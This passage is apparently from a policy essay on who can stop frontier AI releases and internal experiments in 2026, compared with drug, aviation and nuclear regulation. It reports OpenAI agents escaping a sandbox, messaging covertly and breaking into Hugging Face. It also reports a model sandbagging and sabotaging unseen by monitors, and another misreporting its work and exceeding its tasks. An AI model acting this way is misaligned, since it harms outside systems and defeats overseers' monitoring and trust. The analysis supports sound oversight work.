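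Astra might also do harm without anyone asking it to. In July OpenAI had disclosed that some of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then built a test that gave models similar opportunities. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried to attack off-limits systems in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. However, even 100 clean tests would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. Six days after the release, OpenAI updated its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to acknowledge that not observing failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

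*Path to Astra* lists among the safeguards a system that reads the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down before acting, and stops suspicious actions. On release day, OpenAI added in *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. When researchers instructed it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on tests without detection, and it could sometimes carry out sabotage. OpenAI answered that Astra was less likely than Sol to break safety restrictions. This argument is reasonable, but it relies more on the tests of Astra's behaviour, which are less trustworthy if a model can hide what it is doing.

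Critics disputed whether OpenAI had followed its own rules. Its framework requires the company to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified safeguards for that level. OpenAI stopped some of the work and continued the rest under new controls. It had promised on 18 August to update the framework, but had not done so when it rated Astra Critical. Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by staff of two advocacy groups that had criticised OpenAI's restructuring, argued that the company was improvising safeguards when it should have had standards ready.

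OpenAI could reply that it had announced the controls in August, before it settled on the rating, so the rule never required a complete halt. That may be a fair reading of the text, but it is harder to reconcile with the rule's purpose. Like a launch criterion, such a rule should exist before the countdown, and OpenAI was still setting its standard when the model was finished and awaiting release.

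OpenAI has not said publicly who gave the final approval. Under its framework, the decision belonged to Altman or someone he designated, but *Path to Astra* does not say who decided and mentions neither the Safety Advisory Group nor the board's Safety and Security Committee. The committee had the power to halt the release, and OpenAI had written in 2025 that the committee oversees major releases, so it presumably reviewed this one. It may have asked for changes, approved the release outright or simply not used its veto.

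The committee does use its power. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in *Musk v. Altman* that it had twice formally requested a delay, that its requests for more data had held up other models, and that the company had not resisted. He testified in May, so none of this concerned Astra's clearance. Kolter was the only committee member who was not also on the company's board, and the two groups found no public evidence that the committee had its own staff.

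### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September, less than four weeks after releasing Astra, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, as Ray (2026) reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*. The Wall Street Journal first reported the story. According to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, the company had planned an October release, but internal tests showed that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor. It sometimes misreported what it had done, and it went beyond its permitted tasks without checking back.

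Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained the decision to the Journal. Jain said the model had done worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations, which the newspaper did not identify, according to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*. Nobody has reported whether Jain made the decision or only announced it, or whether the Safety Advisory Group or the committee had asked for it.

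The objection to GPT-6.1 Astra was backed by test scores, which the GPT-4o testers had lacked, and this time OpenAI heeded it. OpenAI may have learned from the earlier mistake, or it may find a measured failure easier to act on. It also had more reason for caution after a summer of incidents with its models and a month in which Altman had backed calls to slow AI development. The announcement came at an awkward time, a day before the company's annual developer conference, where it would want to impress customers.

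Comparing a model with its predecessor can reveal that its behaviour has worsened, but it is a poor way to judge whether the model is safe enough to release. If OpenAI relied mainly on the comparison, a model slightly better behaved than GPT-6 Astra would have passed, however risky GPT-6 Astra was. NASA's standards for the shuttle's O-rings drifted in this way. Jain's remarks suggest that OpenAI also had an absolute standard for staying within authorised limits, but the company has not made clear how much weight it gave each standard. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, so customers waited perhaps a month longer than planned for an improved model.

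### Anthropic's pause

Amodei announced in an essay on 30 November 2026 that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. The company had also delayed training its next model, according to the CNN report in Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* reports that it had postponed the full internal deployment of a frontier model too.

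Neither report mentions a failed test or anyone who objected. Amodei described the training delay as a precaution, not a response to an incident. The reports don't give his evidence for the release pause, beyond a general concern that safety work was falling behind. Anthropic's policy specifies who must approve a model, but the company doesn't need anyone's approval to hold one back. It can end the pause just as easily, and the reports don't describe a test that a model must pass before general releases resume.

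The pause probably cost Anthropic a great deal. The company had gone public eleven days earlier, and its value had already dropped from $2 trillion on the first day to around $1.3 trillion. Amodei called the delays "costly". A company that gives up revenue under that kind of pressure is probably sincere about its reasons, but the cost is no evidence that the pause is long enough. Anthropic also decides which models count as new and advanced, and it had continued to update its Mythos and Fable models in the months before the essay.

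### Where a "no" came from

| Decision | Evidence at the time | Known objections | Who decided | How the public knows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT launch, 2022 | Not public | Directors, afterwards | OpenAI's management | Sworn testimony |
| GPT-4 test in India | No prior Safety Board review | Campbell and directors, afterwards | Apparently Microsoft | Sworn testimony and press reports |
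| GPT-4 Turbo, 2023 | Dispute over whether it needed a review | Murati questioned the exemption | Not clear | Sworn testimony |
| GPT-4o update, 2025 | Good scores, uneasy testers | Some expert testers | OpenAI, no person named | Company statement |
| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | Model found serious software flaws | None reported | Anthropic | Company statement and press reports |
| GPT-5.6 preview, 2026 | Not public | White House | US government, for each customer | Press report of Altman's message to staff |
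| GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | Critical rating, better behaviour, weaker monitoring | Advocacy groups | OpenAI, no person named | Company statements |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | Worse than predecessor on two tests | Not reported | OpenAI, no person named | Press reports, company confirmation |
| Anthropic's pause, 2026 | No failed test reported | None reported | Anthropic, announced by Amodei | Amodei's essay |

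In the early OpenAI disputes, the people who might have said no either did not hear of the decision in time or were told their approval was unnecessary. By 2026 both companies were holding models back, sometimes at considerable expense. But every publicly known refusal to release a particular model came from the company's own management or from the government. Kolter's committee may be an exception, although he testified that the company did not resist its requests. There is still no public case of a committee, trust or safety officer stopping a release that the chief executive was determined to make, so nobody knows how well the formal vetoes would work in that situation.

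A company that holds back a model also can't be sure what its competitors would have done. According to Kanchwala's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026), OpenAI has admitted that it often makes safety decisions without knowing other developers' standards. A reviewer who objects to a release may therefore be told that a rival would launch something just as risky, and have no evidence to rebut this.

The public record probably makes the companies look more cautious than they are. A company has good reason to announce that it has held back a model, since this shows restraint and explains a delay, but much less reason to announce that it released one over an internal objection. The GPT-4o case became public because users noticed the fault, and the GPT-4 Turbo dispute became evidence in court because Musk sued. If another release went ahead over objections and caused no visible harm, outsiders could not tell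 it from one that everybody supported.

Little is known about Kolter's two formal delays, and Not For Private Gain could not establish when or why the committee asked for them. OpenAI has not published the contract that gives the committee its power, or explained which decisions count as matters of "safety and security" under it. OpenAI's agreements with the attorneys general of California and Delaware require it to publish an annual report on its mission. In September 2026 the two groups asked OpenAI to disclose in its first report the contract's wording and each time the committee had delayed or halted a model.

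## Decisions made before release

By the time a model is reviewed for release, the developer has trained it, tested it and often let staff work with it for months. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe a release as the last of potentially hundreds of decisions, including which tests to run and which incidents to class as minor. Few of these earlier decisions look like go/no-go decisions. When an engineer picks a setting or leaves a job running, nobody records it as an approval.

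A model can harm outsiders before it is released. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compared this risk to a new aeroplane crashing on a test flight and landing on people who weren't passengers, in Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why*. Models used inside a company often have fewer restrictions than public ones. According to Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, companies often give researchers "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request, and may let internal systems read private code or start training runs.

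### A safety test that reached another company

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test of how well they could attack software. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company wanted the results so that it could choose safeguards before release. It ran the models as agents, which use software tools to work through a task on their own. It switched off protections that customers' versions have so that it could see the most the models could do. The agents were supposed to stay in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer.

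The model that caused most of the damage was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so a pre-release review would not have covered it.

Several ordinary choices made the break-in possible. OpenAI let the agents install software through a shared service that could reach the internet. The agents found flaws in the service and used it to get online and leave messages for one another. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that no OpenAI model had solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks before, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed in their messages came from those 198. The software that reads models' reasoning for signs of trouble was not running on the test. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, is quoted in Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) as saying that the company had underestimated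 what the model could do.

None of this needed formal approval, because OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development only for models rated Critical, and no model had that rating yet.

### Who knew, and who could have stopped it

| Date (2026) | What happened | Who noticed, and what they did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 13 May | Agents used other people's Hugging Face accounts to probe the site | Apparently nobody at the time |
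| Late May | Agents exchanged messages and got online without permission | An internal team saw instances of both |
| 27 June | Security software flagged unusual activity | Responders traced it to the test, and on-call staff advised that stopping it was not required |
| 4–6 July | The shared service crashed | Responders found that agents had gained administrator access, then rebuilt the service |
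| 7 July | OpenAI resumed the tests | OpenAI has not named who approved this |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face caught the intrusion |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the attack without knowing who was behind it | OpenAI got in touch the next day, as a customer worried about its own data |
| 19 July | Security software flagged activity inside OpenAI | Responders began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later |
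| 20–21 July | OpenAI linked its models to the attack | It told Hugging Face, then the public |

OpenAI "missed and failed to act on" several warning signs, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). These failures have different remedies. OpenAI seems to have missed the probing on 13 May, which an independent researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, uncovered months later, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*. Better monitoring might have caught it. On 27 June, monitoring raised an alert, and people reviewed it and understood roughly what was happening, but they let the test run and the agents kept their administrator access for another week.

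The on-call staff only gave advice, and OpenAI has not identified anyone who then decided to continue. Their advice seems to have served as the approval. If so, nobody had to weigh the value of finishing the test against the chance that the agents would do something worse.

The restart on 7 July was the most important decision. By then, the internal team had seen the agents using the service to pass messages in May, and the responders had seen it in June. OpenAI's report states that the leaders who handled the July incident were not aware of the message board or its significance. They had found a break-in to a piece of software, removed the exposed password and blocked the route the agents had used. Given what they knew, restarting was reasonable. If they had known that agents had been cooperating and getting online for weeks, they would have had reason to ask what the agents would try next.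 The agents were back on the internet within a day, through a different flaw.

NASA's launch director was in a similar position before the Challenger accident, because the concern that would have changed his decision never reached him. Thiokol's engineers had objected to that launch, whereas the people at OpenAI who saw the traffic may not have known there was anything to object to. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite a scientific panel set up by the United Nations, which found that engineers did not understand the traffic's wider significance until an audit in July.

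It is uncertain whether an earlier response would have prevented the breach. In its technical report of 26 August, OpenAI wrote that some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response. In a shorter account published the same day, it wrote that they "should have". It also estimated that the monitoring it had by August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate is probably a bit generous, since OpenAI had spent the weeks since the breach studying what the agents did.

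After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own tests and eventually found four incidents in which its models had got into the systems of real organisations, according to Rosenbacke and colleagues. Anthropic had not recognised these incidents before the search.

### Two pauses and a 35-second limit

OpenAI stopped all work on the research model on 25 July. On 18 August it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned training run was still on hold. The reasons were the breach and early evidence that Astra, a model still in development, might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

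OpenAI also set time limits. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of a concern arising. For a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff must then pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. They would therefore need a reason to let the activity continue, whereas in June the responders apparently needed a reason to stop the test.

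On 20 September a research model in training found a gap in its sandbox's internet restrictions and reached an outside chatbot.

| Step | OpenAI's limit | What happened on 20 September |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Monitor alerts staff | 30 minutes | Flagged within 15 minutes |
| Staff rule out a false alarm or pause the run | 30 minutes | A person began reviewing 3 minutes later, but the run continued for about two and a half hours |
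| Model stops producing output | 35 seconds after the instruction, since November | Staff shut the run down by hand |

The run should have stopped automatically. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* quotes OpenAI's explanation that this failure led to "confusion around whether it should have been stopped". The reviewer may have assumed the run was allowed because it was still going. Less than four weeks earlier, OpenAI had promised clearer rules on who could stop a run and who could approve restarting it.

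OpenAI then halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to the Chinese news site ITHome. Work resumed on 1 October, with the models cut off from the internet (The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*). Public accounts attribute both this pause and the one in August to the company without naming who ordered them. I worry more about who decided to end them, because a mistaken pause mostly costs OpenAI money, while the mistaken restart in July harmed someone else.

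In November OpenAI introduced Control Room, a central system that must authorise every research job before a model can produce output for it. Once someone orders a job to stop, the model can do no more work on it after at most 35 seconds. Raj (2026) reports in *Stopped in 35 secs* that Control Room refuses all requests if it breaks down, and that every research job involving agents needs an approved safety case.

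Control Room speeds up the shutdown but not the decision to shut down. As CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out, the 35 seconds begin only after someone or something decides to intervene, and OpenAI has not published how often it has used the system. Alerting staff and ruling out a false alarm could still take an hour under the August limits. On 11 July the agents began sharing working passwords for Hugging Face's systems 26 minutes after first extracting data from them.

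OpenAI is working on software that ends a test if the staff it alerts don't respond, and it eventually wants fully automatic shutdowns for severe problems. This would address diffusion of responsibility directly, because a test would stop if everyone assumed someone else was handling the alert.

OpenAI now also requires a safety review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on sandboxes and monitoring because it can't yet be sure how the model will behave. Once staff use the model, the model can reach the wider internet and the company's internal messages and code, so OpenAI relies more on the model's own good behaviour, along with monitoring. The review before staff use is the more valuable addition because the public can't see that step.

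### What researchers and laws say about internal use

In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix and Pistillo (2025) examined more than 20 legal texts and concluded that governance of the internal deployment of highly advanced AI "appears absent", although some of the texts could cover it under specific interpretations. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) applied hazard-analysis methods from safety engineering to a typical AI company, which they reconstructed from public documents. They found that delays in monitoring and intervention can make otherwise sound controls ineffective.

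They also looked for who held each power. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026) reports that they found no one publicly named as having the power to pause or restrict a model. One named role could approve temporary use before an audit was finished, but no named role could withdraw that approval. Someone inside a company may hold these powers without outsiders knowing. But the study appeared in June, and the confusion at OpenAI in September suggests that the problem was not only a lack of public information.

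AI systems may soon make some of these decisions. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) found that senior people still make the important go/no-go decisions, but that much of the checking beneath them is already automatic. Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 records of agents' work a week, and people read about 50 of them. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published a thorough test of how well its human reviewers catch problems.

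Pistillo and colleagues want companies to list the decisions they reserve for humans, such as large training runs, internal deployments and shutdowns. Including shutdowns seems wrong to me if it rules out automatic ones. A machine that wrongly stops a run wastes time, which is less serious than the breach it might cause by wrongly approving one. A faulty or hostile monitor could keep stopping safety research, so people should be able to restart a run, but they shouldn't have to authorise every stop.

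Companies' frameworks cover some of the period before release. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists plans to test models during training and commitments to halt development if dangerous abilities emerge before safeguards are ready. These commitments depend on the developer noticing the abilities in time. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework applies to models used externally and only "in some cases" to models used internally, where the risk is that a model evades oversight.

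The laws have similar gaps, according to Kwon and Casper, who reviewed them in January 2026. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers to review their risk assessments before they release a model or use it "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines "extensively". Every quarter, developers must also send regulators a confidential summary of the risks from internal use. They must report serious incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, or within 24 hours in both states if lives are in imminent danger. Both laws require developers to assess and report risks, but the company still decides alone whether to release or use a model.

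The EU's AI Act covers systems that a company puts into service for its "own use". Kwon and Casper think this includes most internal deployment, though nobody has tested that interpretation. Companies must submit detailed reports on a model only when it goes on the market, so for a model used only internally, regulators would mostly get a general description of the company's procedures. A federal bill in the US would give regulators access to code and weights on request, but its ban on non-compliant deployment would apply only once a model leaves the developer's custody. Regulators would also have to know that an internal model existed before they could request access to it.

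### The case for lighter internal gates

Developers have good reasons not to treat every experiment like a release. Testing a model with all its safeguards on would underestimate what it can do, so the release decision would rest on bad evidence. Staff are known to the company, unlike anonymous customers, and researchers need access to a model to find its faults. Caution can also delay safety work. OpenAI's August restrictions stopped a significant number of research jobs, and the company had to prioritize moving safety and alignment work to secure systems.

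Monitoring is also expensive. OpenAI estimates that its new system adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it monitors. Amelia Glaese, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, told reporters that requirements "vary with the level of risk that we see" (eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026)). Spending as much to monitor a small model with no tools as to monitor Astra would make little sense.

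These arguments justify switching off the safeguards that make a model refuse, because refusals would spoil the measurement, but not the ones that monitor the model and can stop it. OpenAI could have measured the same abilities in July with its monitors running, at some extra cost.

The argument based on known staff and a controlled environment also assumes that the harm stays inside the company, which it did not in July. Matching controls to risk is sensible, but somebody has to estimate the risk before the test that measures it. OpenAI now requires monitoring for training and tests that use tools if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. If the company underestimates a model's abilities, it could wrongly place the model below that threshold, as it might have done with the July prototype.

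## What the law asks before a risky product is released

In the United States, drug companies and aircraft manufacturers need government permission before they release a new product, although the aircraft manufacturers' own staff do much of the checking. No US law requires an AI company to get permission before it releases a model. A government can license a product, leave the decision to the company and supervise it, or delegate the checking to the company's employees. The choice affects who is held responsible when a product that passed the checks turns out to be dangerous.

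### When the state must say yes first

Under a 1938 US law, a company could sell a new drug 60 days after applying unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected. In September 1960 Frances Kelsey, a newly hired FDA reviewer, received an application for thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe. She thought the safety evidence was inadequate and kept asking for more, which restarted the 60 days each time. The application was still pending in late 1961, when doctors in Germany and Australia linked the drug to severe birth defects. Thalidomide harmed more than 10,000 babies worldwide, but few in the United States.

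In 1962 Congress changed the law so that a new drug stays off the market until the FDA approves it. An overworked or undecided reviewer can no longer let a drug through by doing nothing. The company must show that the drug is safe and, through controlled trials, that it works. On the night before the Challenger launch, by contrast, the burden of proof fell on the Thiokol engineers who objected. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also puts the burden on the applicant, who traditionally needs one licence to build a plant and another to run it.

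Licensing makes regulators cautious, perhaps too cautious. If an approved drug kills people, Congress holds hearings and the reviewers' names come out. But when the FDA takes two extra years to approve a good drug, patients who die waiting usually don't know it could have helped them.

Regulators seldom have to answer in court for a wrong approval. Federal law lets people sue the government for negligence but exempts decisions that involve judgement, as most approvals do. The company's liability depends on the statute. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court upheld damages for a musician who had lost an arm after a drug injection, although the FDA had approved the drug's label. A year earlier, in *Riegel v. Medtronic*, it had ruled that the FDA's full approval of a heart catheter barred most state-law claims against the maker. The rulings differed because Congress had expressly overridden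 state requirements for medical devices but not for prescription drugs.

A third arrangement caps what nuclear operators owe. A 1957 law requires them to carry insurance, and a 1975 amendment also requires them to contribute to a shared fund after an accident. Together these now cover about $16 billion, and operators owe nothing above that limit unless Congress decides otherwise. A legislature that creates a licence therefore has to choose whether to leave the company fully liable, largely protect it or cap what it owes.

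### When the company decides and reports

The European Union lets companies decide whether to release a product and supervises how they decide. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce severe risks and report serious incidents. Developers can show that they comply by following the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary document drafted by independent experts. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

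One commitment in that chapter covers who is responsible for what. It names four responsibilities and describes a way of assigning them that the Commission will presume adequate.

| Responsibility | What the holder does | Who should hold it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Oversight | Supervises how the company manages severe risks | A board committee, such as a risk committee, or another independent body |
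| Ownership | Manages the risks and the response to serious incidents | Executives who run research or products, with managers under them for particular areas |
| Support and monitoring | Helps the risk owners and checks on them | At least one executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not run research or products |
| Assurance | Tells the board whether the process is adequate | A head of internal audit or similar, with outside auditors where appropriate |

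The rule that the monitor may not run research or products resembles NASA's decision after the Columbia accident to separate technical authority from the shuttle programme. Jared Kaplan became Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer while he was also its chief science officer, so he would be an awkward fit for the monitoring role, though Anthropic may have given it to someone else. Under the Code, companies should also give these people enough money, staff and access to do the work, and should not retaliate against employees who raise concerns.

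None of the four roles includes a veto over a release. The Code requires the company to decide whether the risk is acceptable, using criteria it wrote itself, and to hold the model back if the risk isn't acceptable. A chief executive can therefore make the final decision alone, as long as the other roles exist. The Commission's AI Office receives, but does not approve, a report on the model. The report is due by the time the model goes on the market, or up to 15 working days later if the company sends an interim version first.

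The state can block a model only after its release. The Commission can demand documents, test the model itself, and require the company to reduce a risk or to restrict or withdraw the model. Under the timetable in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), these powers began on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties they enforce. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

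California's law has much weaker penalties but makes use of the companies' own rules. The governor signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025 (Morrison Foerster, *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation*, 2025), and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers with revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework, including how they review their safeguards when deciding to deploy a model. With each new model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments and of how far outsiders took part.

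A developer that breaks its own framework can be fined, so a promise that used to be voluntary now has some legal force. But the developer can amend the framework whenever it likes, and has 30 days after a material change to publish the new version and explain the change. Read literally, the law would let it drop a threshold, release the model and give its reasons a few weeks later.

The rule also rewards vague drafting, since a company can't violate a commitment it didn't make. Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi takes this as proof that a company will file one document for the law and keep another "for real". That is a little unfair, because a company has an ordinary legal reason to keep an ambitious internal policy apart from the text that exposes it to fines. But the separation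 does mean that the state may be unable to enforce the more detailed document.

Under California's SB 53, only the attorney general can seek a fine, and the maximum is $1 million per violation. The EU's maximum fine for a company with $50 billion in revenue is $1.5 billion. SB 53 doesn't specifically authorize any official to stop a release.

The law's protection for employees may matter more than its fines. Staff who assess or manage serious risks may warn the authorities about a substantial danger to the public, and the developer may not punish them for it. If one of them shows that a warning contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous channel for these staff, send monthly updates to anyone who complains, and pass the complaints to their officers and directors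 every quarter. In terms of the volunteer's dilemma, the law makes objecting less risky. It also makes it harder for directors to say that nobody had told them, as OpenAI's directors could truthfully say about ChatGPT.

New York nearly adopted a stricter rule. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, prohibited a large developer from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that the legislature amend it. The amended version, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, dropped the prohibition. It is close to SB 53 but requires faster reporting of incidents and creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, a tenth of the original figures.

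If the prohibition had survived, a court could have had to decide after a disaster whether the release had been reasonable. Under the version that became law, the court would mostly decide whether the company had published and reported what the law required and followed its own documents. A company might do all of that even if its decision to release was reckless.

### When company staff check on the regulator's behalf

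The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify a new airliner before it can carry passengers, as a licensing authority would, but it has long let manufacturers' employees do much of the work. At Boeing, about 1,500 people worked in a unit authorised to make certification findings for the FAA. Boeing paid and managed them, and an FAA office of roughly 45 people oversaw them.

One practical argument for this system is that the FAA could not easily hire enough specialists to check every part of an airliner. The people who know the design best also work for the manufacturer. Daniel Elwell, the acting head of the FAA, told senators in 2019 that doing all the work in-house would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. American airlines had also become extremely safe while the FAA was delegating more.

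Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, which killed 346 people, exposed the weakness of the system. The aircraft had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which tended to make the nose rise in some conditions. Boeing added software called MCAS (the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) to push the nose down. MCAS relied on one sensor that measured the angle of the wing to the oncoming air, although the aircraft had two. On 29 October 2018, a faulty reading triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta, and the pilots could not regain control. The same thing happened on an Ethiopian Airlines flight on 10 March 2019.

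The FAA delegated more of the approval as the project went on, from 28 of 87 certification plans at the start to 79 of 91 by late 2016, according to the House transportation committee, which investigated the crashes. During the same period Boeing made MCAS much more powerful. It raised the limit on how far the system could move the horizontal tail at a time from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. It also extended MCAS, which had worked only at high speed, to low speed, where pilots have less height to recover.

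The Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA's flight-test staff knew of the change, but key certification engineers and the staff who decided how much training pilots needed did not. An international panel of aviation authorities similarly found in October 2019 that information about MCAS had reached the FAA in fragments, through groups that had little contact with one another, which made it hard for anyone there to judge the system as a whole.

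The FAA also never received the results of a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and judged the outcome catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react in about four seconds. The House committee found that at least four of Boeing's authorised representatives knew of the test and that none of them told the FAA. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of the representatives who responded had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

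A representative in that position has two superiors, one of whom sets their pay. Each side can also easily rely on the other. A Boeing manager can correctly point out that the FAA certified the aircraft, and an FAA manager that an authorised engineer signed the finding. The House committee noted that the FAA and Boeing each maintained that the MAX had complied with the rules.

In December 2018, after the first crash, the FAA's own analysts estimated that without a fix the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency had already told airlines to remind pilots of an emergency procedure, and it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. The second crash came three months later. The FAA itself decided to let the aircraft keep flying, so delegation explains only part of what went wrong.

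In January 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, most of it compensation for airlines, to settle a charge of conspiring to defraud the FAA. Prosecutors tried only one person, Mark Forkner, a Boeing technical pilot whom they accused of hiding the extended range of MCAS from the FAA's training specialists. A jury acquitted him in March 2022. As in the Deepwater Horizon case, where prosecutors charged supervisors on the rig, nobody senior at the company stood trial.

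Congress kept delegation but changed its terms in a December 2020 act. Manufacturers must now disclose safety-critical information to the FAA. The FAA must approve each company representative individually and assign advisers whom the representatives can contact directly. It must also check a manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will behave before delegating findings on critical systems. An expert panel created by the act reported in February 2024 that Boeing had made interference with its representatives less likely, but that managers could still retaliate through pay and furlough rankings.

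A month before that report, a panel covering an unused door blew off a nearly new 737 MAX in flight. The FAA had already taken back the job of issuing the final airworthiness certificate for each MAX, and in September 2025 it let Boeing resume some of this work in alternate weeks. The FAA can compare Boeing's work with its own, which it could not do for design findings it had delegated entirely.

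### Utah's staged handover

A state can also plan from the start to phase out its checks. On 5 October 2026 Utah began a pilot in which an AI system made by Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a visit to a doctor. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026), the system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. It gets more autonomy as it issues more prescriptions.

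| Prescriptions | What the physician does | Who can stop a wrong prescription |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 to 100 | Approves each one first | The physician, before the patient gets it |
| 101 to 500 | Reviews each one afterwards | The physician can correct it, but the patient may already have used it |
| After 500 | Checks a weekly sample | Nobody, for most prescriptions |

The physician can veto prescriptions at first, then reverse any of the next 400, and after that only inspect them. A named doctor will have approved the 50th prescription, but probably no human will have seen the decision behind the 5,000th. If the 5,000th harms a patient, responsibility falls on the company and on the officials who agreed to the stages. They accepted the residual risk of all the later prescriptions together in October, before the system had issued any of them.

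Five hundred reviewed prescriptions are reasonable evidence against common errors but weak evidence against rare ones. If the physician found no serious mistakes in them, the true rate could be as high as about 0.6%. Sampling after that catches problems slowly. Suppose the system writes 400 prescriptions a week, a physician checks 20, and an update causes serious mistakes in 1% of prescriptions. The chance that a week's sample contains a mistake is about 18%, and on average about 20 patients would get a bad prescription before the physician saw one.

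That may be tolerable for acne cream, which is presumably why Utah started there, but it would be much harder to defend for blood thinners. The state also needs to know how well the system performs, and fixed counts measure only how much it has done. A stronger version would move to the next stage only if the error rate stayed below a set figure, and would require physician approval again after a significant software update. The FAA had no such rule when MCAS changed after delegation had begun.

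### Who would hold the "no" under the pending proposals

Congress has not passed a law on the release of frontier models. The White House has relied on a June 2026 executive order that set up voluntary vetting, and on an accord that the heads of the main AI companies signed in September. The accord consists largely of voluntary measures such as internal and external safety audits, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

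*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main proposals that members of Congress had put forward by early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, give the government power to block dangerous models, and let states keep stronger laws. They differ in whether a company needs approval before releasing a model or can release it unless the government objects.

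Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, a licensing bill introduced on 3 December, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. If the regulator delayed or did not respond, the developer could not release the model, as is the case with drugs.

The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, would leave the release decision to the company after an outside review. Under that version, the regulator would license independent organisations to assess developers, and the commerce secretary could suspend development that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). It would also have barred states from adding obligations in the areas it covered. Trahan's revised plan would no longer bar stronger state laws, as Broadband Breakfast's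 *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports, and Obernolte has not formally joined it. The plan contains no binding federal safety standards, so an official would have to show that danger was imminent without a failed criterion to point to, which would make a suspension harder to justify.

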